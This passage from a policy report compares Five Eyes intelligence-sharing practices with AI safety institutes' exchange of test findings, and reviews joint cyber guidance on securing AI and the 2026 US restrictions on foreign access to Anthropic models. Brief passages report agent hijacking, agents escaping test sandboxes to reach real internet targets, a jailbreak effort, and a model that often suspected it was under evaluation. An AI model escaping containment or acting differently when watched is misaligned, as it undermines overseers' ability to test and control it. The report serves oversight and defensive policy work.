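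American recipients also need permission before they take operational or legal action based on an ORCON report, because acting on intelligence can expose its source. Under the 1946 regulations, commanders had to send a reconnaissance flight or arrange other cover before attacking a target found through intercepts, so that the enemy would have another explanation for the attack. If the developer blocked the criminals' exact technique an hour after they discussed it, the criminals might guess that somebody was reading their messages.

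Originator control can also weaken oversight. Privacy International points out that governments have treated their own oversight bodies as third parties, so a national watchdog may need a foreign agency's consent to examine a report. An AI institute that adopted the rule without an exception for oversight might be unable to show Parliament the evidence for its advice.

### Why states share or withhold

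In *Defection and Hierarchy in International Intelligence Sharing*, the political scientist James Igoe Walsh analyses intelligence sharing as a problem of cheating. He writes that a partner can cheat by passing what it receives to outsiders or by supplying intelligence that is incomplete, distorted or invented. Both are hard to detect because agencies hide how they get their information. A government that does catch a partner cheating can't easily complain in public without revealing what the two had been sharing.

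States share anyway when they expect to gain enough. Some trade intelligence for intelligence, while others want money, protection or help with something else. After the war Britain kept sharing partly because it hoped for American help in developing atomic weapons. Congress ended most nuclear cooperation less than five months after the two countries signed UKUSA. The signals partnership continued, so both sides must have valued it for its own sake.

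A government that badly needs a partner it doesn't trust may try to control that partner's agencies. The United States feared that Soviet-bloc spies had penetrated West Germany's services, so it paid for most German intelligence work and became the dominant partner, as Walsh explained in Oxford Research Group's *Intelligence Sharing*.

Britain is harder to classify. In the article, Walsh attributes the openness between London and Washington partly to considerable American control over British intelligence. According to Webb's (2010) review, Walsh's later book, *The International Politics of Intelligence Sharing*, puts more weight on common interests and presents the partnership as one that needed little formal structure. UKUSA's main duties fall equally on both sides, which fits the book better, though one side could still depend heavily on the other in practice. Webb also doubts that the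 richer country always dominates, since the United States sometimes needs information that only one or two partners can supply.

Even close allies sometimes deceive each other. Walsh (2021), in *Article Review 152*, discusses Melinda Haas and Keren Yarhi-Milo's theory that a government planning military action may tell an ally everything, share limited but truthful information, conceal its plans or lie. The choice depends heavily on what the government would lose if the ally found out, so an ally with few ways to retaliate is more likely to be deceived. Walsh suggests that partners post staff in each other's agencies, where they may notice deception, and build shared facilities, which give each side something to withdraw if the other deceives it.

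UKUSA gave liaison officers access to most of the areas where the other country produced communications intelligence, but this access also has limits. In *Beyond NOFORN*, Corbett and Danoy (2022) were still urging American agencies to stop applying the NOFORN restriction to Five Eyes representatives working inside them.

### New Zealand, Snowden and the drug boats

In early 1985 New Zealand's government, which had banned nuclear weapons from its ports, refused a visit by the USS *Buchanan* because the United States would not say whether the ship carried any. The United States cut much of the intelligence it gave New Zealand and ended most military cooperation. In 1986 it suspended its defence commitment to New Zealand under the ANZUS treaty. Australia and Britain could keep sharing their own intelligence with New Zealand, but originator control prevented them from passing on American reports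 to fill the gap.

New Zealand nevertheless stayed in Five Eyes. Its signals agency continued to work with the other four and opened a new interception station at Waihopai in 1989. The journalist Nicky Hager later reported that far more signals cooperation had survived than the public knew. According to American diplomatic cables released by WikiLeaks, intelligence ties were fully restored in 2009, more than 20 years after the cut.

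The United States withheld some intelligence to punish New Zealand in a dispute about ships, so fear of cheating does not explain this case well. It continued much of the signals work, from which it also benefited because New Zealand covered the South Pacific. An AI institute whose work the Americans rely on might likewise keep its technical contacts during a political dispute but lose access to finished American findings.

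The Snowden disclosures were a failure of secrecy. In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents taken by Edward Snowden, an American contractor at the NSA. Many belonged to other Five Eyes partners, and British officials said one set of seized files contained about 58,000 classified British documents. The partners had shared so widely that one contractor in Hawaii could expose all of them. Australia also faced diplomatic consequences when Indonesia recalled its ambassador from Canberra after reports that Australia had targeted the Indonesian president's phone.

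The documents also showed that the partners' trust in one another had limits. Newsday's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published* had described UKUSA as including the partners' agreement not to spy on each other. But a leaked 2005 draft NSA directive set out policies that would let Britain and the United States each spy unilaterally on the other's citizens. In 2015 a British tribunal ruled that Britain's arrangements for receiving some NSA data had been unlawful until December 2014 because the public knew too little about the safeguards.

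No country left Five Eyes after Snowden's leaks in 2013, and the sharing continued. This supports Webb's argument, made in 2010 after the WikiLeaks disclosures, that common interests would matter more than damaged trust. But the other four members may have stayed mainly because they depended on American intelligence, so their staying is poor evidence that the group keeps secrets well. Secrets had also leaked before Snowden. Geoffrey Prime spied for the Soviet Union while working at GCHQ, and a Canadian naval officer, Jeffrey Delisle, sold allied secrets to Russia from 2007 until his arrest in 2012. Institutes that share jailbreaks through such a system should expect some of them to leak eventually.

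The most recent break was over how a partner used intelligence. CNN reported in November 2025 that Britain had stopped sharing information about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean more than a month earlier. For years Britain had helped the US Coast Guard find such boats, stop them and arrest the crews. In September American forces began destroying boats and killing people aboard. British officials reportedly believed the strikes were illegal and did not want to be complicit. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, dismissed the report, and the British government declined to discuss intelligence matters.

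If the report was right, Britain withheld intelligence on one subject and the rest of the relationship carried on. The intelligence was accurate and nobody had leaked it, but Britain objected to a new use the United States had found for it. The 1961 agreement limits information to the purpose for which a government supplied it, but after handing the information over, the supplier has no practical way to enforce that limit and can only stop sending more.

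AI institutes could face the same problem. UK AISI might tell CAISI that a model is good at breaking into a certain kind of network so that CAISI can warn American companies. If an American intelligence agency then used the finding against a foreign target, UK AISI would have to decide whether to keep reporting such findings.

### How AI institutes differ

Governments own the intelligence their agencies collect, but an AI institute usually tests a model that belongs to a company. The institute and the company can therefore both claim to be the originator of a finding, and a partner may need consent from each. An annex to the 1961 agreement lets contractors with security clearances receive classified material. But those contractors work for the government, whereas an AI developer supplies the model being tested and can stop supplying it.

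Intelligence agencies and AI researchers also have different secrecy habits. The 1946 regulations required people to stay silent indefinitely, even after a secret had appeared in the press. Many AI researchers expect to publish their work, share code and discuss methods with colleagues abroad. Most of their results also lose sensitivity quickly, so a system built for permanent secrets would withhold findings that could have been public within months.

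If an institute let only a small list of cleared specialists work on its tests, the quality of testing would suffer because fewer people could catch the kind of grading and scoring mistakes that turned up in the Network's joint exercises. The institute could instead clear a small group for the dangerous material and have everyone else work on harmless versions of the tests.

UKUSA's 1956 text lets either side end the agreement on notice, much as the 2025 technology deal does, and the partnership has still lasted 80 years, so the legal basis is less of a problem than it might appear. The more important difference is that UKUSA has detailed appendices on liaison officers, couriers, codes and terminology, so officials know what to do day to day. Intelligence staff also risk prison if they leak, which someone who reveals an unclassified test result normally does not.

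The partners also have less to offer the United States in AI safety than in intelligence. New Zealand could offer a listening post in a part of the world where the United States had few of its own. But most frontier models come from American companies, and CAISI can ask for access to them itself. UK AISI can offer skilled testers and sometimes a second opinion, which are valuable but easier to do without. A jointly run secure testing centre, with staff and equipment from both countries, would give the United States more to lose by ending the cooperation. The base at Pine Gap in central Australia, which Australia and the United States operate together, has a similar effect.

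Intelligence agencies can do much of their work without telling the public, but an AI institute usually can't, because people outside government have to act on its findings. The UKUSA agreement bans giving intelligence to anyone who would exploit it commercially unless the other partner consents. But whoever most needs a warning about an AI model may be a competitor of the company whose model the institute tested.

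### Which rules the institutes could adopt

| Five Eyes rule | Does it transfer to AI institutes? |
|---|---|
| Tell a partner when withholding a method, and roughly what it is | Yes, with little change |
| Ask the originator before passing material on | Yes, if the developer approves a list of recipients before testing starts |
| Mark each item with the countries that may have it | Yes, with an added date for reviewing the restriction |
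| Write a version without the sensitive parts | Yes, where those parts can be separated |
| Use material only for the purpose given | Partly, since the supplier can't enforce it |
| Exchange all raw material without waiting for a request | Only for open-weight models and the institutes' own tests |
| Keep secrets indefinitely | No |
| Bar commercial use | No, though an institute could limit what a competitor learns |

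The duty to describe what is being withheld is probably the most useful of these, because it takes little effort and needs no new secure network. If CAISI kept back a tool for drawing out a model's hacking ability, it could tell UK AISI that the tool existed and roughly how much it raised the model's score. The British testers would then know, without seeing the tool, that their own lower score was probably an underestimate.

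Getting the developer's approval in advance could be just as practical. ODNI encourages agencies to agree with likely readers beforehand on who may receive a report, which avoids a request for each new recipient. An institute would avoid those requests by naming recipients in the testing contract. The developer could still object to other recipients, but it would have to give written reasons, and a panel chosen by the developer and both institutes would settle the dispute.

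Companies might be less wary of the EU's AI Office and accept wider sharing if the office agreed to a purpose limit, promising not to use a test result as evidence against them. The promise would be hard to keep if the result revealed a serious breach of EU law, and the office might prefer not to receive the result on those terms.

The "display only" marking suits some kinds of material better than others. A British tester could show Canadian colleagues a transcript of a successful attack on a screen in London. The Canadians could judge whether the transcript supported the score, but they could not rerun the attack or search thousands of pages for scoring errors.

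## Joint Five Eyes guidance on deploying and securing AI systems

Since November 2023, the Five Eyes countries' cyber security agencies have published at least six joint guides on AI, sometimes with other countries. In June 2026 the heads of the agencies issued a joint warning. The agencies involved are mostly those that protect each country's government and business networks, rather than the AI institutes.

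### How the series developed

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, led the first guide, *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023). Its main partner was the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a different body from CAISI. The two agencies published the guide on 27 November, less than four weeks after the Bletchley summit. Agencies from 18 countries endorsed it, including Chile, Israel and Nigeria, according to NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*. The 18 countries included eight of the Network's ten later members, all except Kenya and the EU. The guidelines are mainly for companies that provide AI systems, and cover design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance.

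Australia led the second guide, on using AI safely, in January 2024. It covers systems an organisation runs itself and those another company hosts. Participants differ on how many agencies wrote it. NCSC-NZ's *International guidance for organisations engaging with AI* (2024) puts the number at 13 organisations, while the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) lists Australia and 14 other agencies from 10 countries.

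Smaller groups wrote the later documents:

| Subject | Date | Lead | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing AI systems | 27 November 2023 | Britain, with the United States | Agencies from 18 countries |
| Using AI | 24 January 2024 | Australia | Five Eyes agencies and others |
| Running AI systems | 15 April 2024 | United States | Seven Five Eyes agencies |
| Data for AI systems | 22 May 2025 | United States | Six agencies from the Five Eyes countries except Canada |
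| AI in industrial control systems | 3 December 2025 | United States and Australia | Seven Five Eyes agencies, Germany and the Netherlands |
| AI agents | 30 April 2026 (CISA's notice followed on 1 May) | Australia | Six Five Eyes agencies |
| Statement by agency heads | 22 June 2026 | Joint | Six Five Eyes agencies |

The agencies did not explain why Canada was absent from one guide or why Germany and the Netherlands joined another. Changes in who takes part matter less for public guides than for secret reports, because a country can read a public guide even if it did not help write it.

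Several of the guides are marked TLP:CLEAR, a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, which security teams use to tell recipients how widely they may share information. The strictest label, TLP:RED, limits material to the individuals who received it. Amber and green labels allow progressively wider sharing, and TLP:CLEAR sets no limit. According to CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), a source may use TLP:CLEAR when information carries "minimal or no foreseeable risk of misuse". AI institutes could apply the same test to their own results, which would let them release advice on securing a model's weights but not a working jailbreak.

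### What the April 2024 guide covers

NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) gives the most detailed advice on protecting a model. It appeared two weeks after Britain and the United States signed their memorandum on AI safety. The NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center led the work, with CISA, the FBI, and the national cyber centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom as co-authors.

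The guide is for organisations that run an externally developed AI system on their own premises or in a private cloud, such as a bank that installs an open-weight model on its own servers. It is most relevant where attackers have strong reasons to break in. It does not apply to organisations that only use a system run by others, such as a bank whose staff use a chatbot over the internet.

The agencies divide their recommendations into three groups. The first covers the computers and networks around the model. The person responsible for the organisation's cyber security should also be responsible for the AI system's. The organisation should get a threat model from the developer, which describes who might attack the system and how. It should run the model inside a sealed-off environment, assume that an intruder may already be in the network, and be able to cut all incoming connections in an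 emergency.

The second group concerns the AI system itself. A model downloaded from elsewhere may contain malicious code, so staff should inspect it in a separate secure area before using it. They should compare hashes to confirm that nobody has altered the files, check what users send to the model, and log its inputs and outputs. This group also includes the advice on protecting weights.

The third group of recommendations covers daily operation. Administrators should log in from special workstations, using more than a password. Outside experts should try to break into the system before it goes into use. When the organisation switches to a new version of the model, it should repeat the full evaluation, because the new version may behave differently even if the surrounding software hasn't changed. The organisation should delete models and encryption keys it has finished with so that nobody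 can recover them.

### How the controls protect a model's weights

Two-person control requires two authorised people to take part in any access to the weights. This makes theft harder for a dishonest employee and for an outsider who has stolen one employee's login details. Edward Snowden's leaks showed how much damage one person with broad access can do.

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 administrators have access to the weights, and each has a 1% chance per year of deciding to steal them or losing control of their account. If a theft requires only one administrator who has failed in either way, the chance that it is possible in a given year is about 18%. If it requires two, the chance falls to about 1.7%. These figures assume the failures are independent, but one convincing fake email could catch several administrators at once.

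If the stored weights are encrypted, someone who steals a disk or a backup can't read them without the keys. The agencies recommend keeping the keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device designed to stop anyone from copying them. Encryption gives weaker protection while the model is running, because the computer normally has to decrypt the weights to use them.

Isolated storage keeps the weights in a vault or a separate, tightly restricted part of the network. This makes the weights harder to reach for attackers, who often first take over an ordinary office computer and then move towards more valuable systems.

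The last main control is to limit what the model's interface returns. Some interfaces return both the answer and the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. Attackers can use such details to infer things about the model or reconstruct some of its training data, which is called model inversion. An interface that returns only the answer gives attackers less information.

| Control | Attack it makes harder | What could still succeed |
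|---|---|---|
| Two-person control | Theft by one insider or through one stolen account | Two insiders working together |
| Encryption with keys in a hardware module | Reading weights from a stolen disk or backup | Taking them from a computer that is running the model |
| Isolated storage | Reaching the weights from an office computer | Misusing an approved connection |
| Minimal interfaces | Working out private details from the model's responses | Training an imitation on its ordinary answers |

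The agencies also suggest switching off communication hardware that a storage machine doesn't need and shielding the machine against side-channel attacks, in which an attacker learns secrets from physical traces such as power use or radio emissions.

### What the controls mean for an AI institute

An institute that receives the weights of an unreleased model would need nearly all of these measures. Its researchers might want the weights to study the model's internal workings or retrain it. But holding them would make the institute a target for anyone trying to steal the model, and each partner with a copy would need its own vault, key module and trusted administrators. That would be a heavy burden for an institute with 20 or 30 staff, so weights are poorly suited to sharing across the Network.

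When the institute runs an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, it has no reason to hide the weights, because anyone can download them. But it still has to check the files for malicious code and keep the model separate from its other systems. If its researchers retrain the model to remove its refusals or improve its hacking, the institute does need to protect the new weights, because nobody else has them.

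*Deploying AI Systems Securely* doesn't cover an institute that tests through a company's interface, and the company has to protect the weights. That is a large practical advantage of testing this way. But the institute still has its own secrets, including its test questions, jailbreaks, transcripts and the login details for its special access. If it can use the model with the misuse filters off, an intruder who steals the login details may be able to do the same. So the guide's advice on strong logins, secure workstations and monitoring is still worth following.

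The agencies recommend logging a model's inputs and outputs, which helps to catch intruders. But a company that keeps these logs also keeps a copy of the institute's private test questions. To stop the company from training on those questions, the institute would need the testing contract to specify who can read the logs and when the company deletes them.

### Guidance on data and industrial systems

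NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) covers three risks: a supplier can provide bad data, an attacker can "poison" the data, and the data a system receives in use can gradually stop resembling its training data. The agencies recommend ten general practices, such as tracking where data came from, encrypting it, and signing it digitally so that later changes can be detected.

Digital signatures would also help institutes that exchange tests. If somebody altered the answer key in a shared set of questions, two institutes could get different scores and spend weeks looking for the reason. With a signature, they could check that they had the same version.

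The agencies also advise that an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input, though this advice fits testing less well. It makes sense for transcripts, which may repeat a secret question and answer it. But a score of 60% on a secret test reveals much less than the questions do, and an institute that applied the rule strictly could never publish the score.

The December 2025 guide covers AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as dams, water treatment works and traffic signals. CISA and its partners ask operators to understand the risks of AI, consider whether they need it, set up oversight, and plan for failures. Some of the risks exist even without an attacker. False alarms can distract operators or cause needless shutdowns, and people who rely on AI may forget how to run the equipment by hand.

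### What the guide on agents adds

A manipulated AI agent can use its tools to take harmful actions, as well as give bad answers. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) groups the risks of agentic AI under privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability.

One of the guide's examples shows the risk from privileges. A company lets an agent approve purchases and gives it access to email, contracts and financial systems. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments. The records look normal because a trusted agent took every action. The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity, only the access it needs, and credentials that expire soon.

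Poor configuration can leave old permissions in force after circumstances have changed. Behavioural risks include an agent that disables security updates because somebody told it to keep a computer running as much as possible. Structural risks arise when agents depend on one another and one agent's error spreads to the rest. Accountability suffers when several agents contribute to a decision and nobody can work out which one made the mistake.

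The agencies want people, not the agent, to decide which actions need human approval, such as deleting important records or sending data out of the network. In July 2026, less than three months after the guide appeared, agents in UK AISI's hacking test acted against real targets on the internet. A human check on outgoing connections might have stopped them. But the guide is for organisations that give agents ordinary work, and a tester has to let an agent attempt things a business would forbid.

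The guide's discussion of evaluation is the part closest to the institutes' work. It warns that agents may behave differently when they are being tested, and that small changes in wording can affect the results. It recommends sampling several responses to draw out an agent's full ability, and varying its tools and freedom to act. It also says that gaps left by current methods can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". It asks researchers to share evaluation findings across the field, while suggesting that organisations share actionable threat intelligence with "trusted partners".

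Until testing and standards improve, the agencies advise using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. This advice is hard to reconcile with the guide's introduction, where they note that agents increasingly support critical infrastructure and defence. The guide gives organisations already using agents this way plenty of advice on limiting the damage, but little help in deciding which uses to stop first.

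### The agency heads' statement of June 2026

In their June statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), the heads of six Five Eyes cyber security agencies warn boards and executives that frontier models will change both attack and defence within "months", not years. They lead CISA, the NSA's cyber security directorate, and the cyber centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

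The Five Eyes agencies ask leaders to understand their organisation's risks and who is accountable for them, put basic security first, give their security chiefs authority and money, and stay involved as threats change. Their practical advice is to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install patches faster, deal with old, unsupported systems, restrict who can log in, and rehearse for a breach.

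The signatories acknowledge that these actions "are not new". Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) called the warning unprecedented, but the trade site Piracy Monitor's *“Five Eyes” security agencies want closer scrutiny to AI* pointed out that officials and vendors have made similar appeals for years. Both descriptions are fair, since the warning adds a new deadline to old advice.

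There is good public evidence for at least one of the old remedies, installing updates promptly. Experiments by Xiao and colleagues on turning patches into attacks show why a company that waits weeks to update is taking a bigger risk than it used to.

In the statement, the agencies also urge organisations to use AI to find security flaws, watch for unusual behaviour and respond to incidents. Less than two months earlier, they had advised keeping AI agents away from sensitive tasks. An organisation could follow both pieces of advice by using AI to search code for flaws and leaving people to act on the findings. An AI agent that responds to incidents by itself would need the kind of access the agencies warned against in the earlier guide.

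### What the partners published and what they kept

The agencies' published advice resembles the part of an intelligence report below the tearline, which leaves out intelligence sources. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* cites 19 works, all public, and describes no attack that the agencies themselves detected. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint advisory on deploying AI systems securely* warns that state actors in particular may try to take over AI systems to steal information, but it names no state and gives no example.

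For most of the advice, this secrecy matters little to readers. An engineer can understand why two-person control works without knowing what intelligence, if any, prompted the recommendation. The secrecy matters more for the June statement, which forecasts that frontier models will "exceed current industry expectations" but doesn't explain why. The forecast may be based on intelligence about foreign hackers, on tests of unreleased models or only on public results. NCSC-NZ's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026) mentions that New Zealand's cyber centre was using frontier models and working with their providers, so at least one signatory had some direct experience. A hospital deciding whether to replace its old computers this year would still have to take the forecast largely on faith.

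The series therefore shows that a restricted group of governments can publish useful conclusions while protecting its sources. It is weaker evidence that the group could do the same with the institutes' most sensitive results. The guides give defensive advice, which is easy to publish because it helps defenders far more than attackers. They don't contain working jailbreaks or reports on named models, which are much harder to divide into public and private parts.

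Publishing the guidance to everyone also helps rivals. A Chinese developer can use it to protect its model weights, which may make Western espionage harder but also makes criminals less likely to steal a powerful Chinese model. The agencies evidently accepted this tradeoff when they set no limit on sharing the guidance.

### Criticisms and evidence of uptake

Critics have found the advice too general from the start. SiliconANGLE's *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023) described the first guidelines as a "curious collection of common sense suggestions" that repeated long-held security principles. The agencies can reasonably reply that AI systems run on ordinary computers and attackers often get in through ordinary weaknesses. The later guides are also more specific, especially on model weights and AI agents, but they rarely rank their recommendations.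 *Deploying AI Systems Securely* summarises the "particularly important" measures in eight points, which is still too many for an organisation that can implement only three.

The guides are also voluntary. The guide on running AI systems recommends hardware protections for weights only "as feasible", so a company could do very little and still claim to be following it. Binding rules would make such claims easier to check, but cyber agencies from five countries can't write one law for all five. Detailed legal requirements could also go out of date quickly.

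National governments can turn the advice into something firmer. Britain's technology department, DSIT, built on the 2023 guidelines in its *Code of practice for the cyber security of AI*, though the code is also voluntary. In a 2024 consultation, 80% of respondents endorsed the government's plan, and support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. These figures don't show how many organisations changed their practices.

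There is little evidence that developers use the guidance. The agencies could learn more by asking the leading developers a few precise questions, such as whether an employee acting alone can copy a model's weights and where the company keeps its encryption keys. They could repeat the survey each year and publish the totals without naming any developer. If most developers still let one person copy the weights, the agencies would know that a lack of advice was no longer the problem.

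## The US restrictions of 2026 and whether allies can rely on access

When the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies published their joint warning on 22 June 2026, a US legal order barred foreign nationals, including those of the other four countries, from accessing Anthropic's two newest models. In September the White House restricted access again, this time for UK AISI in particular, through a request that companies could in principle have refused.

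### The June order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two models were similar underneath. Fable 5 was available to the public, with extra restrictions on subjects such as cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos 5 was available only to trusted partners. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that Anthropic received a directive on 12 June to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. The company could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for every customer.

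The directive was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. US export rules let the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, published by Just Security, notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Lutnick's letter cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a rule about exports that might help military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Using that rule to require a licence for every foreigner in the world was unprecedented, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

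The legal dispute is about whether Anthropic exports a model when a foreigner gets answers from it but never sees its weights or code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. A bill in Congress would give the department the power over remote access that it assumed it already had when it sent the letter. Commerce could reply that a rival can train a copy of a model on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because a rival can also reverse-engineer ordinary compiled software, and the rules don't count showing compiled software to a foreigner in the United States as an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June.

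Accounts of what prompted the order differ. Anthropic said officials had described a possible narrow way around its safeguards. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that this is believed to refer to UK AISI. The institute's red-team lead had announced on 9 June that it had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. Mayer Brown cites reports that an American company had raised concerns with officials. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, told Congress in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. Kessler pointed to CAISI when asked who had done the analysis, according to S&P Global (2026). If the British finding did contribute, UK AISI helped to trigger an order that shut out British users, which would give allied institutes a reason to disclose less about their findings in future.

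Keir Starmer's government spent the following weekend asking for an exemption. A source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one (Stan, 2026, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*).

On 26 June Commerce allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex to a second letter, and to their foreign employees. An unnamed source said there were more than 100 organisations, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). All of the organisations were American, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out.

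The order stopped applying to foreigners on 30 June, when Commerce dropped the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. Foreign partners had to wait longer for Mythos 5, because Anthropic and the government were still working out who could have it. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing it only in September.

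It is unclear whether the order interrupted UK AISI's testing. The institute had examined Fable 5's safeguards by 9 June. The letter made no exception for allied governments, so under its terms Anthropic would have needed a licence before UK AISI could continue. Chatham House says such restrictions affect foreign AI institutes, but does not report that British testing stopped. On 8 July, a week after the order ended, Narayan told Parliament that the institute was receiving recent frontier models before deployment, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

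### The August framework and the order of review

The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in early August. It consists of cybersecurity tests that measure a model's hacking ability before release, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. The White House has kept the text private, so the 2 June executive order that called for the framework is the best public guide to who sees a model when. The order allows US agencies access to a model that meets a classified threshold for up to 30 days before any trusted partner, so UK AISI gets access second at best. If a developer releases a model publicly straight after the US review, allies cannot test it before release. RUSI contrasts the classified threshold with the EU AI Act, a published law that sets out when the AI Office may demand access.

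The scheme is voluntary, but Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the order's procedure. A developer that gave UK AISI a model before US agencies had finished would not be breaking the executive order, though it might still worry about getting a letter like the one in June.

### The September request and its reversal

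Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September. The Financial Times later reported that UK AISI had not received it for testing, though comparable American organisations had, and that this was the first major model withheld from the institute before launch. Anthropic did not explain the decision, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that only US organisations had the model and that it was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners.

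UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that the institute lacked access to the model. A Cabinet Office spokesperson avoided criticising Anthropic and pointed out that UK AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. The unnamed senior official who wanted American systems secured first said this was the policy for every new frontier model. The British test of GPT-6 Astra is consistent with that policy only if US agencies had already finished testing the model.

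Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connects the request to three models that the companies had launched on 22 September: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The official's reason fits these models less well than it fits Mythos 5.1, because attackers can use a model once it is on general sale, at least with its safeguards on, whether or not British testers have seen it.

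The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) adds that the reversal followed behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan and covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) says that Trump's representatives, Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters.

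| Event | On the record | From unnamed sources or press reports |
|---|---|---|
| June order | Anthropic's statement, the letter itself and Kessler's testimony | Which warning prompted it |
| British request for an exemption | None of the main details | The weekend of lobbying and the "zero chance" reply |
| Withholding of Mythos 5.1 | De Zoete's acknowledgement and Anthropic's launch announcement | That no major model had been withheld before |
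| September request | No confirmation from a named US official | The request and the reason for it; an unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg |
| October reversal | No announcement from the White House | The decision and Narayan's part in it |

The interruption is usually said to have lasted 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. But UK AISI waited at least 40 days for Mythos 5.1, because the reversal came 40 days after that model's release. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 just 84 days after Mythos 5, so a 40-day wait could take up nearly half the time that a model is the newest in its line.

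Access has since resumed for at least one important model. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) includes a test of a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which makes its good behaviour in such tests harder to trust. Such findings are useful to any government that relies on test results, including the US government.

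### What stopped and what continued

The September request stopped access to particular models, so UK AISI couldn't produce its own pre-release findings about them. CAISI could have sent its findings to UK AISI instead, but neither government has said whether this happened. Without access to the models, British testers couldn't have checked those findings.

Methods and incident reports continued to circulate. Inspect is open source, so no government could withdraw it from the institutes that use it. In September, Anthropic published a review of four incidents in which its models had reached the open internet during tests that were meant to be closed, and in October UK AISI published its study of Mythos 5's behaviour. The Five Eyes agencies had also issued joint advice while the June order was in force. The restrictions therefore affected the sharing that is hardest to replace, but not the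 kinds that were mostly public anyway.

The US–UK memorandum of 2024 could not have prevented either episode. Its published summary limits sharing to what national law allows, and the Commerce Department presented its June letter as legally binding. That department houses CAISI and had signed the memorandum. The September request went from a White House office to companies, and the memorandum doesn't govern companies' decisions about access. Nothing in the summary required the United States to warn Britain beforehand.

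### What Britain and other allies did next

Britain responded partly by turning to other partners, renewing its agreement with Canada on 13 October. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had already promised to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue common international safety standards. According to Butcher, Narayan planned to amend a cyber security bill so that operators of critical infrastructure would have to report more AI-related breaches. This would help the government learn about attacks, but it would not give UK AISI access to unreleased models.

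In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for further action. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) names the lack of statutory powers over model access as one of ten gaps in British AI safety policy. The committee also began gathering evidence on a global convention. But ministers were still struggling to agree how far AI rules should go, according to Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026).

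Other plans aim for independence from American developers. RUSI reports that a group including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK will design a "fully sovereign" British frontier model, and that the European Commission has proposed measures to build up the EU's own AI tools and infrastructure.

### A repaired delay or revocable access

On a reassuring reading, the two governments had a short disagreement and resolved it. Both restrictions ended within weeks, the September one after British lobbying. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra shortly before the dispute became public and Mythos 5.2 after it. The Next Web had suggested that Anthropic's next frontier model would show whether Mythos 5.1 was an exception. Opus 5.5 came out while the request was apparently in force, but by that standard UK AISI's testing of Mythos 5.2 is a good sign.

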